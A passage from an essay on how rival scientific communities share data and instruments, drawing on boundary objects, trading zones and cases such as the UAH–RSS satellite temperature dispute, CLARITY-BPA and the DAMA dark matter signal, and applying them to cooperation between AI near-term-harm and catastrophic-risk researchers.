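Star and Griesemer call the specimens, notes and maps boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. They describe four kinds:

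- A repository is an indexed collection, such as a museum or library. People take what they need from it without having to negotiate over their purposes.
- An ideal type is a general description that fits no single case exactly, such as the concept of a species.
- Coincident boundaries enclose different contents within the same outline. The amateurs' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps of the same state showed ecological zones.
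- A standardised form makes scattered people record the same information in the same way.

Repositories and forms have close counterparts in AI testing. A results repository could keep every answer a model gave, along with the exact prompt, model version and settings. A near-term harm researcher could then compare the answers given to speakers of different dialects, and a catastrophic risk researcher could search the same records for even one success at a dangerous task. Neither could do this with only average scores, just as Grinnell could do little with an unlabelled skin.

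Star and Griesemer also assert that protocols are "sure to fail" if they simply impose one group's vision on the rest. One museum is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and their own account complicates it, since Grinnell wrote the rules and Alexander controlled the budget, the hiring and the expeditions. The collectors' main protection was probably their freedom to leave. A trapper could sell skins to someone else, and an amateur could stay at home.

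As the term "boundary object" became popular, Star came to think that people were using it too loosely. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), also published in English as *This Is Not a Boundary Object*, she explains that the original idea had three components: interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups can understand the same object differently; the way the object is organised to meet the needs of people's work; and the movement back and forth between a loose common version and more precise local ones. Most later authors kept only the flexibility, which makes almost anything a boundary object, since people attach different meanings to nearly every word and symbol. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a university guide to the idea, suggests that attempts to design such objects may go wrong because designers concentrate on the object and neglect the process that produces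 it.

Star's stricter definition excludes some candidates, such as the phrase "AI safety". Both AI communities use the phrase, but they mean different things by it and neither organises its work around it, so sharing it achieves little. A collection of test results would qualify if both communities added to it under common rules and each drew its own more specialised datasets from it.

### Trading zones

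Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics have separate journals and conferences, and theorists and experimenters often disagree about what exists and how to prove it. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of physics Peter Galison asked how they still manage to build things together. He found a model in anthropology. Two peoples can agree on rules for exchanging goods even if the goods mean entirely different things to each of them. A trading zone is a setting in which groups coordinate in this limited way.

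A dispute over the electron in the early 20th century shows how little agreement such trade requires. Experimenters were measuring the mass of fast-moving electrons, while four theorists, Hendrik Lorentz, Max Abraham, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein, disagreed about what mass was. Lorentz and Abraham thought that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, and Einstein made no such assumption. All four still accepted that the measurements bore on their theories. When one set of results went against Lorentz, he wrote that he must abandon his hypothesis. Einstein suspected that the experimenter had made mistakes, but he accepted that such an experiment could count against his theory. He worked out predictions for it and designed a version of his own.

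Galison's main example is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the United States set up in late 1940 to develop radar. Physicists and electrical engineers worked side by side in one room, with a section for each component of a radar set. They faced a problem that neither profession could solve alone. Radar used microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of ordinary electrical components, so the engineers' usual circuit calculations failed. The physicists could describe the waves with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but solving them for every piece of hardware was impractical.

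The physicist Julian Schwinger and his group got around this by replacing each complicated piece of microwave hardware, on paper, with a simple imaginary circuit that had the same inputs and outputs. Engineers could use this "equivalent circuit" in their normal calculations without following the physics behind it. Galison compares such methods to a pidgin, the simplified language that traders develop when they have no common language. A pidgin sometimes grows into a creole, a full language that children learn from birth, and he thinks biochemistry developed from biology and chemistry in a similar way. Schwinger also learned from the engineers' habit of ignoring whatever does not affect the output. After the war he applied it to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with matter, and this work won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

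The two groups in the radar laboratory did not trade as equals. *Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) acknowledges that the physicists had more prestige and controlled the programme, and that the war pushed both groups into working together. It also describes a more equal case, a clash around 1990 between mathematicians and string theorists over how many curves of a certain type fit in a particular geometric space. Two Norwegian mathematicians used a computer and got 2,682,549,425. The physicists used a method that the mathematicians found incomprehensible and got 317,206,375. The Norwegians then discovered an error in their program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. The two groups went on to write papers together and set up conferences and graduate programmes.

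That exchange began with a single number that both sides had reason to care about and that could show either of them to be wrong. Some questions in AI evaluation are similar, such as how often a given model refuses a given request under fixed settings. If two teams get different answers, at least one of them has probably made a mistake or run a different test. Disputes over how much risk a society should accept are different, because finding an error won't end them.

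The radar laboratory and the string theorists also differ in how much choice the participants had. In 2007 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman classified cooperation between groups by whether it is voluntary or coerced, and by whether the groups stay different or end up with a single culture.

| | The parties stay different | The parties end up with one culture |
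|---|---|---|
| Willing | Fractionated: they share an object, or rely on people who understand both sides | Inter-language: they develop a common language and perhaps a new field |
| Coerced | Enforced: the stronger party sets the terms and the weaker complies | Subversive: the stronger party's culture displaces the weaker's |

The Berkeley museum was a fractionated trading zone, which is the realistic model for two AI communities that expect to keep disagreeing. They could cooperate without a common theory of risk, but they would need some people with what Collins calls interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a specialty competently without being able to do its research. The coordinator of a joint red-team pool, for instance, would have to talk sensibly with both bias auditors and biologists. The lower row shows that cooperation can disadvantage the weaker party. If a company admitted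 only outside testers who accepted its software and its categories of harm, both communities might take part, but on the company's terms.

### What outsiders have to learn

Open access to a tool does not make it equally easy for everyone to use, because people who are used to it stop noticing what it takes to use it. Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder explored this problem in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), a study of the Worm Community System, software built for geneticists around the world who worked on the same species of tiny worm. The developers had consulted these geneticists at length, and those who used the system liked it. But many geneticists had trouble getting connected or fitting the system into their work, and many turned to the new World Wide Web instead.

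Star and Ruhleder concluded that whether something counts as infrastructure depends on who is using it. A system that one group uses without thinking can be an obstacle to another. Infrastructure embodies the conventions of the group in which it developed, which newcomers absorb as they join and outsiders have to study deliberately. It also keeps the limits of older systems, as computer keyboards kept the typewriter's layout.

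A test harness typically requires a prompt, an answer and a rule for scoring the answer. An engineer who has used one for years may hardly notice these conventions. A sociologist who studies welfare offices would have to learn the programming first, and might then find that the harness has no way to represent the harm in question, such as an official trusting a bad recommendation because there is no time to check it. Giving the sociologist a free copy would not solve either problem. If engineers from one group write the software, the other group has to do most of the work of sharing it, unless someone pays for training and lets the newcomers help design the format.

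### Four conditions for sharing

The following four conditions are a synthesis of these authors' cases. None of the authors offers a checklist, and nobody has tested the conditions as a set.

1. The shared object serves each side's own purpose. The trappers wanted money, and an appeal to evolutionary theory would have been wasted on them. A benchmark that one community supports only out of goodwill is likely to lose that support when funds run short.
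2. Everyone collects material in a standard way. Grinnell could use an amateur's specimen because the notes followed his format. Test results likewise need common records of the prompt, model version, settings and scoring rule.
3. Interpretation stays free. The electron theorists used the same measurements without agreeing on what mass was. Two communities could record the same model behaviour while one called it discrimination and the other called it a failure of control, provided that the repository did not require a single verdict.
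4. Neither side can change the terms alone. A group that builds its research on a shared dataset takes a risk if the other group can rewrite the categories or withdraw access.

The fourth condition has the weakest historical support, because Grinnell set the museum's rules and the physicists ran the radar programme. Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argues that creating a boundary object always involves some exercise of power. The case for the condition is that people need more say in the rules when they cannot easily leave. Berkeley's collectors did not need a vote because they could take their animals elsewhere. A researcher who can reach a company's unreleased model only through one approved system does not have that option.

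### Did the theorists study only successes?

The main objection to this literature is that it favours cases where cooperation succeeded. Star and Griesemer chose a museum that had lasted eighty years and explained why it worked. A failed museum might have had equally good forms. They partly concede this, acknowledging that they tell the director's and patron's stories more fully than the collectors', partly because the university's central archive kept the administrators' papers. They also acknowledge that the cooperation model has limits, and they name coercion and silencing among the other ways groups settle their differences.

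Galison does mention failures. Neutronics, a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to create after 1945, more or less disappeared, and some pidgins that Koreans and Americans used during the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. But he says little about why some exchanges last and others don't, so the four conditions may describe successful sharing without being enough to produce it.

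The museum also differs from the AI dispute in that its participants were not rivals. Most wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and the rest were paid to take part. Trappers did not compete with Grinnell for research grants, and amateur naturalists did not publicly dismiss zoology as a distraction from real problems. Scientific rivals who had to decide whether to share data or instruments are a harder test of the four conditions.

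## What happened when scientific rivals shared data or experiments?

Scientists whose reputations depended on opposing answers have shared satellite readings, laboratory rats, experimental protocols and test scores. Sharing usually helped them identify where they disagreed. It also brought them closer to agreement, mainly when both sides recognised the same things as mistakes.

### One set of satellites, two temperature records

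Since late 1978, American weather satellites have carried instruments that measure microwaves given off by oxygen in the air. Warmer oxygen gives off more, so the readings can be used to estimate the temperature of thick layers of the atmosphere. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) were the first to build a long temperature record from them. By the early 1990s their record showed little or no warming in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, while thermometers on the ground showed a clear rise. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* (2006), people used this mismatch to challenge climate models and question whether humans were warming the planet.

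Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a research company in California, processed the same readings independently. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which ran the satellites, supplied the data, so neither group could withhold it from the other or dictate how to analyse it. They could differ in their analysis. Engineers had designed the instruments for weather forecasting, which does not need a steady record over decades. NOAA flew nine of them, each on a satellite that sank and drifted differently. Finding a trend of a tenth of a degree per decade requires estimating the effects of these changes and subtracting them.

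RSS found the first large error in 1998. To isolate the lower troposphere, UAH combined two kinds of view from each satellite: it multiplied the temperature from the nearly vertical views by four and subtracted three times the temperature from the slanted ones. But the satellites were sinking by more than a kilometre a year on average, because even very thin air slows them down. Sinking changes the angle of the slanted views more than that of the vertical ones. By RSS's calculation, it added a false warming of 0.052°C per decade to the slanted views and 0.008°C to the vertical ones. UAH's formula turned this into a false cooling:

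4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052 ≈ −0.12°C per decade

Removing the error changed the trend for 1979 to 1995 from 0.05°C of cooling per decade to 0.07°C of warming. UAH accepted that the satellites were sinking, but at about the same time it made other corrections that largely cancelled the change.

One of those corrections was itself wrong. A satellite's passes over a given place slowly shift to a different time of day. If they shift from afternoon to evening, the record will show a cooling that never happened. UAH estimated the effect by comparing views to the satellite's left and right, where the local time differs by some minutes. According to SCNAT's *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, UAH then corrected for the drift in the wrong direction. Mears and Wentz explain in *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements*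 that each side's temperature already combined views up to 25 minutes apart, and that the formula exaggerated the difference. In their example, the ground and all the air above it warm by 1°C an hour during the morning. A measurement made 20 minutes early should come out 0.33°C too low, but UAH's method made it 0.61°C too high.

Christy and Spencer helped their rivals find the mistake by giving Mears and Wentz the numerical values of their time-of-day correction. RSS could then compare these with its own values, which were based on a climate model. Some of UAH's values looked physically odd. For example, a correction for a higher layer implied large daily temperature swings far out over the southern oceans, where the water should keep temperatures steady. UAH does not seem to have shared its computer code, however. A contributor to *More satellite stuff* (2005), a post on the climate scientists'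 blog RealClimate, doubted that anyone outside UAH had it. If so, an intermediate result was enough for RSS to find an error that had gone unnoticed in the final temperature record for years.

UAH published a new version in August 2005, with a notice, quoted in Climate Audit's *Satellite Measurements* (2005), that named Mears and Wentz as the discoverers of the problem. Mears and Wentz compared the trends since 1979, in degrees Celsius per decade:

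| Record | Whole globe | Tropics |
|---|---|---|
| UAH before the 2005 correction | 0.087 | −0.015 |
| UAH after the correction | 0.125 | 0.051 |
| RSS | 0.192 | 0.153 |

The groups still argued about how serious the error had been. UAH correctly wrote in its notice that the change of 0.035°C per decade was within its published margin of 0.05°C, but the change was also about 40% of the previous trend. RealClimate objected that the margin did not cover outright mistakes, and that Christy had used the faulty data in testimony to the US Senate to cast doubt on climate models.

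Meanwhile the US government had brought the rivals together to write a joint assessment. Carl Mears led the chapter on errors in the data, with Christy and Spencer among his co-authors. The 2006 report concluded that the discrepancy in global warming rates "no longer exists", although the tropical data remained puzzling. Kerr's *No Doubt About It, the World Is Warming*, a news article in *Science*, quotes the report's chief editor, Thomas Karl, on the "tremendous advantage" of having opponents across the table. Christy called the process "a pretty draining experience".

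The two groups never reached the same trend. Christy and Mears both helped write *Tropospheric Temperature* (Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues, 2023), which lists a trend for 1979 to 2022 of 0.13°C per decade from UAH and 0.21°C from RSS. The 0.08°C gap is slightly larger than the gap left after the 2005 correction, and only about 0.01°C of it comes from the groups measuring different layers of air. The satellites NOAA-14 and NOAA-15 recorded different amounts of warming while both were in orbit, and the choice of which to trust affects the whole record.

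RSS caught UAH's errors, but that doesn't show that RSS is right about the remaining gap. A team at NOAA recently reprocessed the readings, using the newest instruments to calibrate the older ones, and also got a trend of 0.13°C per decade. But RSS and UAH no longer disagree about whether the lower atmosphere is warming, only about how fast. UAH's own figure had reached 0.16°C per decade by February 2026, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Global Temperature Report* (2026).

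### One set of rats, two conclusions

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans. It can mimic the hormone oestrogen, and 93% of Americans aged six and over have detectable amounts in their urine. *Advancing human health risk assessment* contrasts a few studies that followed official testing guidelines and supported the safety of current exposures with hundreds of mostly small academic studies that pointed to possible harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had judged BPA safe, but many academic researchers thought it had relied on the wrong studies.

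Three federal bodies, including the FDA, tried to settle the matter with a joint experiment, CLARITY-BPA, which began in 2012. In the core study, an FDA laboratory tested rats for up to two years according to the official guidelines. University researchers received animals and tissue from the same experiment to investigate their own questions. *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, a 2023 opinion by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), confirms that the academic studies used the same doses and living conditions as the core study. If the two sides got different results, they could not attribute them to different breeds of rat or to contaminated cages in one side's laboratory.

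The FDA had more control than the universities because its laboratory housed and dosed every animal, although the agency had already taken a public position on BPA. Whoever chooses the breed of rat and the method of dosing can make an experiment more or less likely to detect a hormonal effect. Two arrangements limited the FDA's influence. According to *Consortium-Based Science*, which describes the plan, the academic researchers helped set the protocols. Nobody measuring the tissue knew which animals had received which dose, because the National Toxicology Program, another of the three sponsors, held the codes.

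The agencies released a draft of the core study in 2018, and the FDA concluded that approved uses of BPA were still safe. Critics found evidence of harm in the same programme. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a 2023 commentary, argues that the lowest dose affected organs including the brain, prostate, ovary, mammary gland and heart, and that some of these effects appeared in both the core study and the academic studies. *Fighting Bisphenol A-Induced Male Infertility*, a 2021 review, says that the results "intensified the controversy".

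The two sides could disagree about the same rats because they had different rules of evidence. In simplified form:

| Issue | Guideline testing | Academic hormone research |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Standard outcomes, such as body weight, organ weight and visible changes in tissue | Outcomes that the biology of hormones suggests, such as behaviour and the development of the brain or mammary gland |
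| What makes a study reliable | Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on procedures and records that inspectors can check | Sensitive methods and similar findings from independent laboratories |
| A change that is not itself a disease | Weak evidence until someone links it to illness | Possibly an early stage of harm |
| An effect at a low dose that disappears at higher doses | Probably chance | Possibly a real hormonal effect |

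The last row caused the most trouble. A large animal study makes hundreds of comparisons between treated and untreated groups. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about five in every hundred will look like effects even if the chemical does nothing. Toxicologists who work with guidelines therefore look for effects that grow with the dose, as most poisoning does. This is a sensible way to exclude chance results, but hormones act at very low concentrations, and the body may respond less to a high dose than to a moderate one, partly because cells can become less sensitive when a hormone is plentiful. To an endocrinologist, the method also excludes some of the effects the experiment was supposed to look for.

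Testing more rats would help show whether a particular low-dose effect was due to chance, but it would not settle how regulators should treat such effects in general or whether a subtle change in a gland counts as harm. Although the programme fixed the doses and concealed the codes in advance, it did not require either side to accept the other's interpretation of a low-dose result.

Regulators have since moved further apart. In 2023 EFSA lowered its temporary 2015 limit on daily intake by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. Agencies in North America, Australia and Asia still regard current dietary exposure as low risk, according to *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, a 2025 paper on the highest dose in the core study that caused no adverse effect.

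CLARITY-BPA could not show which of them was right, partly because it had not measured a type of immune cell called Th17. EFSA based the new European limit on changes in the cells. The European Medicines Agency, which disagreed with EFSA, argued that BPA had not affected these cells in CLARITY-BPA, but the 2023 commentary replies that nobody in the programme had measured them. People can treat a large shared experiment as authoritative even on questions it did not test.

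The experiment was still useful because it clarified the dispute, though it didn't narrow it. Before it, either side could dismiss the other's results by pointing to differences in the animals or the doses. Afterwards, both sides had to defend their rules for interpreting results, which had caused much of the disagreement.

### Protocols that opponents wrote together

In an adversarial collaboration, rivals design a study together and agree in advance which results would count for or against each side's view, to try to avoid disagreeing later about what the results mean.

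#### Telepathy

An early attempt concerned telepathy. In a ganzfeld experiment, a "receiver" relaxes with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and steady noise in the ears while a "sender" in another room concentrates on a picture or film clip. The receiver then tries to pick the right one from four. Guessing should succeed 25% of the time, and parapsychologists reported that receivers did better. In 1985 the psychologist Ray Hyman, a sceptic, and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton published competing analyses of these experiments. Hyman blamed flaws in the methods, and Honorton argued that the flaws could not explain the results.

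Hyman and Honorton wrote *A Joint Communiqué* together instead of continuing their argument. The *Journal of Parapsychology* published it in 1986 and reprinted it in 2018. They had realised that they agreed on more than their debate suggested. Both accepted that the collection of experiments contained a statistically significant effect, and that researchers could not plausibly have produced it just by hiding their failures. They still disagreed about whether the effect was evidence of telepathy. They left that question to future experiments by a wider range of researchers working to stricter standards, which they spelled out.

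Honorton's laboratory, which had begun a new series of experiments before the communiqué, later reported 11 studies that complied with the guidelines. Receivers again did better than chance. Hyman commended Honorton for meeting most of the agreed standards but remained unconvinced, because odd patterns in the data made him doubt that others could repeat the results. Across 59 ganzfeld studies that appeared after the communiqué, receivers picked the right target about 30% of the time, five percentage points above chance. Parapsychologists regard this as a successful replication. However, some of those studies may not have followed the guidelines, and small defects or selective publication, as well as telepathy, could produce a gap of that size.

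The communiqué gave the two men common standards and removed some of the suspicion between them, but they still weren't equally willing to believe in telepathy. Someone who thinks a claim would overturn much of physics will still consider an undiscovered flaw the more likely explanation for a small effect, even after a careful study. Hyman's demand for more replications was reasonable, but he could keep repeating it because the agreement had not specified how many would be enough.

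#### Consciousness

The Cogitate consortium, which tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience, tried to specify more in advance. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts the information widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integration within a system, which its supporters expect to find mainly towards the back of the brain. The leading proponents of both theories, including Stanislas Dehaene for the first and Giulio Tononi for the second, co-wrote the protocol with neutral researchers. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published it as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

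Participants looked at images, such as faces and letters, that stayed on a screen for different lengths of time. The different durations let researchers compare the theories' predictions about the beginning, middle and end of an experience. Workspace theorists expected a burst of activity in the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back to stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible.

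The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people, divided into three groups. One group had functional MRI scans, another had the magnetic fields outside their heads measured, and the third were patients with electrodes that surgeons had placed inside their skulls. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, which describes some of the data for reuse by other researchers, notes that independent laboratories collected the recordings. The theories' proponents could therefore influence what the experiment tested, but not the collection of the data.

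Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Some of each theory's predictions failed. The front of the brain responded when an image appeared but did not show the predicted second burst when it vanished, and the back of the brain did not show the predicted sustained synchronisation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later analysis, argues that weak instruments cannot explain the missing second burst, because the same recording sites had picked up a strong response when the image appeared and other areas responded clearly when it vanished.

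The consortium did not declare a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that a failed prediction rarely refutes a theory by itself, because an assumption connecting the theory to the experiment may be wrong. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that some other theories also predict activity in the front of the brain, so even a successful prediction would not have singled out one theory. Still, the proponents had endorsed the predictions that failed, so they could not plausibly say that an opponent had invented the test. The work continued in 2026, when Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi, published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for experiments on monkeys and mice.

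The collaboration did not calm the wider field. The consortium announced its first results in the summer of 2023. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented the theory as leading and well tested, and argued that the experiments had not tested its central claims. In November, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary, judged that integrated information theory had not won but that its rival had "certainly" done worse.

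Gieryn would call the letter boundary-work, an attempt to expel a rival from science. It came soon after the rival had submitted to an unusually public test, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes joint experiments will improve relations. But the signatories had a point about the test, because an experiment on where and when brain activity occurs reveals little about whether consciousness is integrated information, and a theory can gain prestige from a trial that tests only its less important claims. The letter also showed that a joint protocol commits only the people who agree to it, and that others in the field can still reject its questions.

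### A common score for speech and translation

In the cases so far, the rivals shared data but interpreted it using their own methods. US government programmes in speech recognition and machine translation went further by giving every research group the same task and scoring their results the same way.

Earlier research on language technology had depended on demonstrations. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of researchers in the field, describes a small community that received "patient money" from the US military's research funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which did not ask for specific results. One interviewee recalled that a system succeeded if it made people exclaim that no machine had done such a thing before. Demonstrations gave outsiders no good way to tell whether one approach was better than another, or whether a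 system would work on sentences its inventors hadn't chosen.

From the mid-1980s, Charles Wayne at DARPA and Fred Jelinek at IBM promoted what became known as the common task framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how it spread through speech recognition and translation, with DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data, and then into other language research. Competing groups developed their systems using the same examples, then ran those systems on test material the groups had not seen. All the answers were scored by the same procedure.

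Researchers usually scored speech recognition systems by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the ship leaves at noon" and the system writes "the sheep leaves noon", it has got one word wrong and left one out. That is two errors in five words, or an error rate of 40%. A linguist and a statistician could both accept this score even if they disagreed about how speech works.

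*More than Marketing?* (2024) explains that researchers no longer had to wait for occasional formal evaluations to measure their progress. They could repeatedly change a system, score it and keep the changes that improved the score. Clear goals and ready-made tasks also made it easier for new groups to enter the field. Systems were judged by their error rates rather than by their developers' reputations or connections.

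The score favoured some kinds of research over others. Statistical systems, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, benefited most, because their designers could adjust them automatically to improve the result. A linguist who had written grammatical rules by hand might understand a sentence's structure better but score no higher. The problem was worse in translation, because a sentence can have many good translations. Automatic scores that count the words and phrases shared with a human version penalise correct translations that use different words. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA's money and authority made the framework the norm in AI and encouraged the shift from hand-written symbols and rules to machine learning.

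IBM was also not a neutral referee. Its researchers favoured statistical methods, helped to shape the framework and supplied some of the data. This mattered even without a conspiracy, because people tend to think a good test captures what they are trying to do. Groups with other aims had to show progress on IBM's and DARPA's terms or look for money elsewhere. Pressure from DARPA grew over time. One interviewee in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* summed up the agency's attitude under Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001, as "show me the metrics".

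The score was only one reason statistical methods won. They also made speech recognition and translation useful to ordinary people, which decades of hand-written rules had not done. Some interviewees said metrics rose partly because the field had grown too large for everyone to keep track of progress through personal contacts. The sources don't show how much each of these causes mattered. But the long argument between the two approaches ended mainly because one side took over the field, rather than because the sides reached an agreement.

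A similar pattern may have occurred in machine learning. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks focused on accuracy favoured deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. Several other approaches faded after about 2014. When prestige depends on the top score, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". They also blame the pursuit of scale for privacy violations, underpaid data work and high energy use, harms that accuracy scores don't measure.

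### How far do these cases apply to AI?

In all of these cases, the rivals kept their own theories, and some important part of the work was outside either side's control. NOAA supplied the satellite readings, the National Toxicology Program held the dose codes, and independent laboratories recorded the brain activity. Hyman had to judge experiments he had not run, but he had helped write the standards for judging them. The speech and translation programmes came closest to breaking the condition that neither side can change the terms alone, and they also did the most to change who held power in the field.

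The satellite dispute narrowed most because anyone would agree that a correction with the wrong sign is a mistake. When two teams report different refusal rates for the same AI model, one of them may have made an equally clear mistake. If they keep the model's answers and the intermediate steps of their scoring, each team can look for the other's mistakes, as RSS did with UAH's time-of-day correction. If they publish only a final score, they will find it much harder to learn why they disagree.

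RSS also had a strong reason to look for errors, because its record conflicted with UAH's and at least one of them had to be wrong. Near-term harm researchers and catastrophic risk researchers seldom make competing predictions about the same measurement. A finding that a model discriminates against women does not contradict a finding that it can help someone make a weapon. Sharing data would let the two communities check each other's work, but they may not bother unless a funder pays them to or they find a question on which they expect different answers. Some forecasters have looked for such questions in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

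The larger difference is that most of these scientists agreed on which question was worth answering. Christy and Mears both wanted to know how fast the troposphere was warming, and neither thought the other's subject distracted from a more urgent problem. The AI communities also disagree about priorities, which shared measurements would not settle. A near-term harm researcher could accept every result of a weapons test and still think the money should have gone to studying wrongful arrests.

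CLARITY-BPA is the closest parallel, because its participants also disagreed about how much evidence should lead to action. A regulator who demands a clear pattern across doses is more likely to miss a harmful chemical, while one who acts on scattered low-dose effects is more likely to restrict a harmless one. Catastrophic risk researchers and their critics face much the same choice when an artificial test produces a single alarming result. They could at least say before the test what each of them would conclude from such a result. They could agree, for example, to treat a single occurrence only as proof that the behaviour is possible, and to use a separate test to measure how often it happens. They might still want different policies, but they would have less room to reinterpret the experiment to suit their views.

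## What happened when rivals kept their instruments separate?

The two satellite groups could check each other's calculations, but both depended on the same instruments. Rivals who build their own instruments can check the measurement itself. How well this works depends partly on why the instruments are separate. Sometimes one group withholds its equipment or data, and the others have to start from nothing. Other times, groups agree to keep part of their work separate so they can catch each other's mistakes.

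### DAMA's yearly signal

Dark matter is an unidentified substance that makes up about a quarter of the universe. If our galaxy is full of dark matter particles, the Earth should run into more of them in June, when its motion around the Sun adds to the Sun's motion through the galaxy, than in December, when the two motions are opposed. DAMA, a team of physicists from Italy and China, looked for this yearly cycle with very pure sodium iodide crystals under Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. A particle that hits an atom in the crystal can produce a tiny flash of light.

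DAMA first reported a cycle in 1997, and its larger experiment, DAMA/LIBRA, kept finding one until 2024. The effect is small but very regular. In 250 kg of crystal, it amounts to about 13 more flashes a day than average in early June and 13 fewer in early December. Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-independent results from DAMA/LIBRA-phase2-empowered*, put its significance at 15.3 standard deviations. Physicists usually accept a discovery at five, a level that chance would reach about once in 3.5 million tries. Chance can't explain DAMA's cycle, but some seasonal change in the laboratory or the equipment might. The team says it has excluded every such cause anyone has proposed.

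Detectors made of other materials could not settle whether DAMA had detected dark matter. *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026) describes xenon detectors as more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA's, and they had found no evidence of dark matter. The team behind one of them has since reported a single event that might be dark matter, according to SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), but one event is far too few to support DAMA's claim. Comparing xenon results with DAMA's still requires assumptions about how dark matter behaves, because it might interact with sodium or iodine and hardly at all with xenon. To avoid those assumptions, other teams needed sodium iodide detectors.

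### Why the test took 28 years

The crystals were hard to get. Ordinary sodium iodide contains radioactive potassium, which produces flashes similar to those DAMA was looking for. According to Physics Today's *Disputed dark-matter result gets put to the test* (2016), the manufacturer Saint-Gobain cut this contamination to less than a hundredth of the usual level, at no less than ten times the usual price. DAMA asked the company to keep its methods confidential and not to make sodium iodide for any other experiment. Frank Calaprice, a Princeton physicist planning a rival experiment, called this "a weird thing" because he would have expected DAMA to want confirmation. A Saint-Gobain scientist replied that the agreement had ended years earlier and that other groups had lacked the money, so DAMA's secrecy explains only part of the delay.

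DAMA has also not published its data, so nobody else can repeat its analysis. This matters because DAMA subtracts each year's average from that year's readings, which could create a false cycle. If the background radiation falls steadily during the year, the subtraction leaves high values at the start and low ones at the end, and the pattern repeats each year. The COSINE-100 team used a similar method on its own readings and produced a false cycle about as large as DAMA's, but with its peak at the opposite time of year. A false cycle with DAMA's timing would require a background that keeps rising, which is hard to explain because radioactive contamination decays. DAMA has since analysed its last three years of readings without subtracting yearly averages and reports the same cycle, but outsiders can't check this without the data.

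Instead, two teams built new detectors. ANAIS-112 began running 112.5 kg of crystals under the Spanish Pyrenees in August 2017. COSINE-100 ran in South Korea from October 2016 to March 2023, with 61.3 kg of usable crystals. *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest joint result, using about six years of data from each. The table gives the size of the yearly cycle in flashes per day, per tonne of crystal and per kiloelectronvolt (keV), a unit of energy.

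| Experiment | Flashes of 1–6 keV | Flashes of 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|
| DAMA/LIBRA | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| ANAIS-112 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 combined | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

The combined figures are consistent with no cycle and conflict with DAMA's by 4.68 standard deviations in the wider energy range and 3.53 in the narrower one. In *DAMA/LIBRA and dark matter*, Busoni, Cornell and colleagues (2025) compared the experiments at each energy instead of adding the energies together, and found a conflict of 5.1 standard deviations. The joint result appeared 28 years after DAMA's first claim and 13 years after ANAIS received its first crystals.

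DAMA can still reply that the new crystals are not identical to its own. An atomic nucleus that recoils from a collision gives off less light than an electron with the same energy. DAMA assumes that a sodium nucleus gives off 30% as much, but the ANAIS team measured about 21% in its crystals. If both figures are right, flashes that DAMA records at 2–6 keV would appear at about 1.3–4 keV in ANAIS. The ANAIS team also searched that range and found no cycle. When Busoni and colleagues repeated their comparison using DAMA's figures for DAMA's crystals, the conflict fell only to 4.63 standard deviations.

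Bernabei and colleagues nevertheless argue that readers should consider the differences in detectors, shielding, electronics and analysis. They dismantled their apparatus in autumn 2024, as planned, so nobody can run it beside another detector to see how much those differences matter. The evidence is now strongly against dark matter as the cause of DAMA's cycle, but the actual cause remains unknown.

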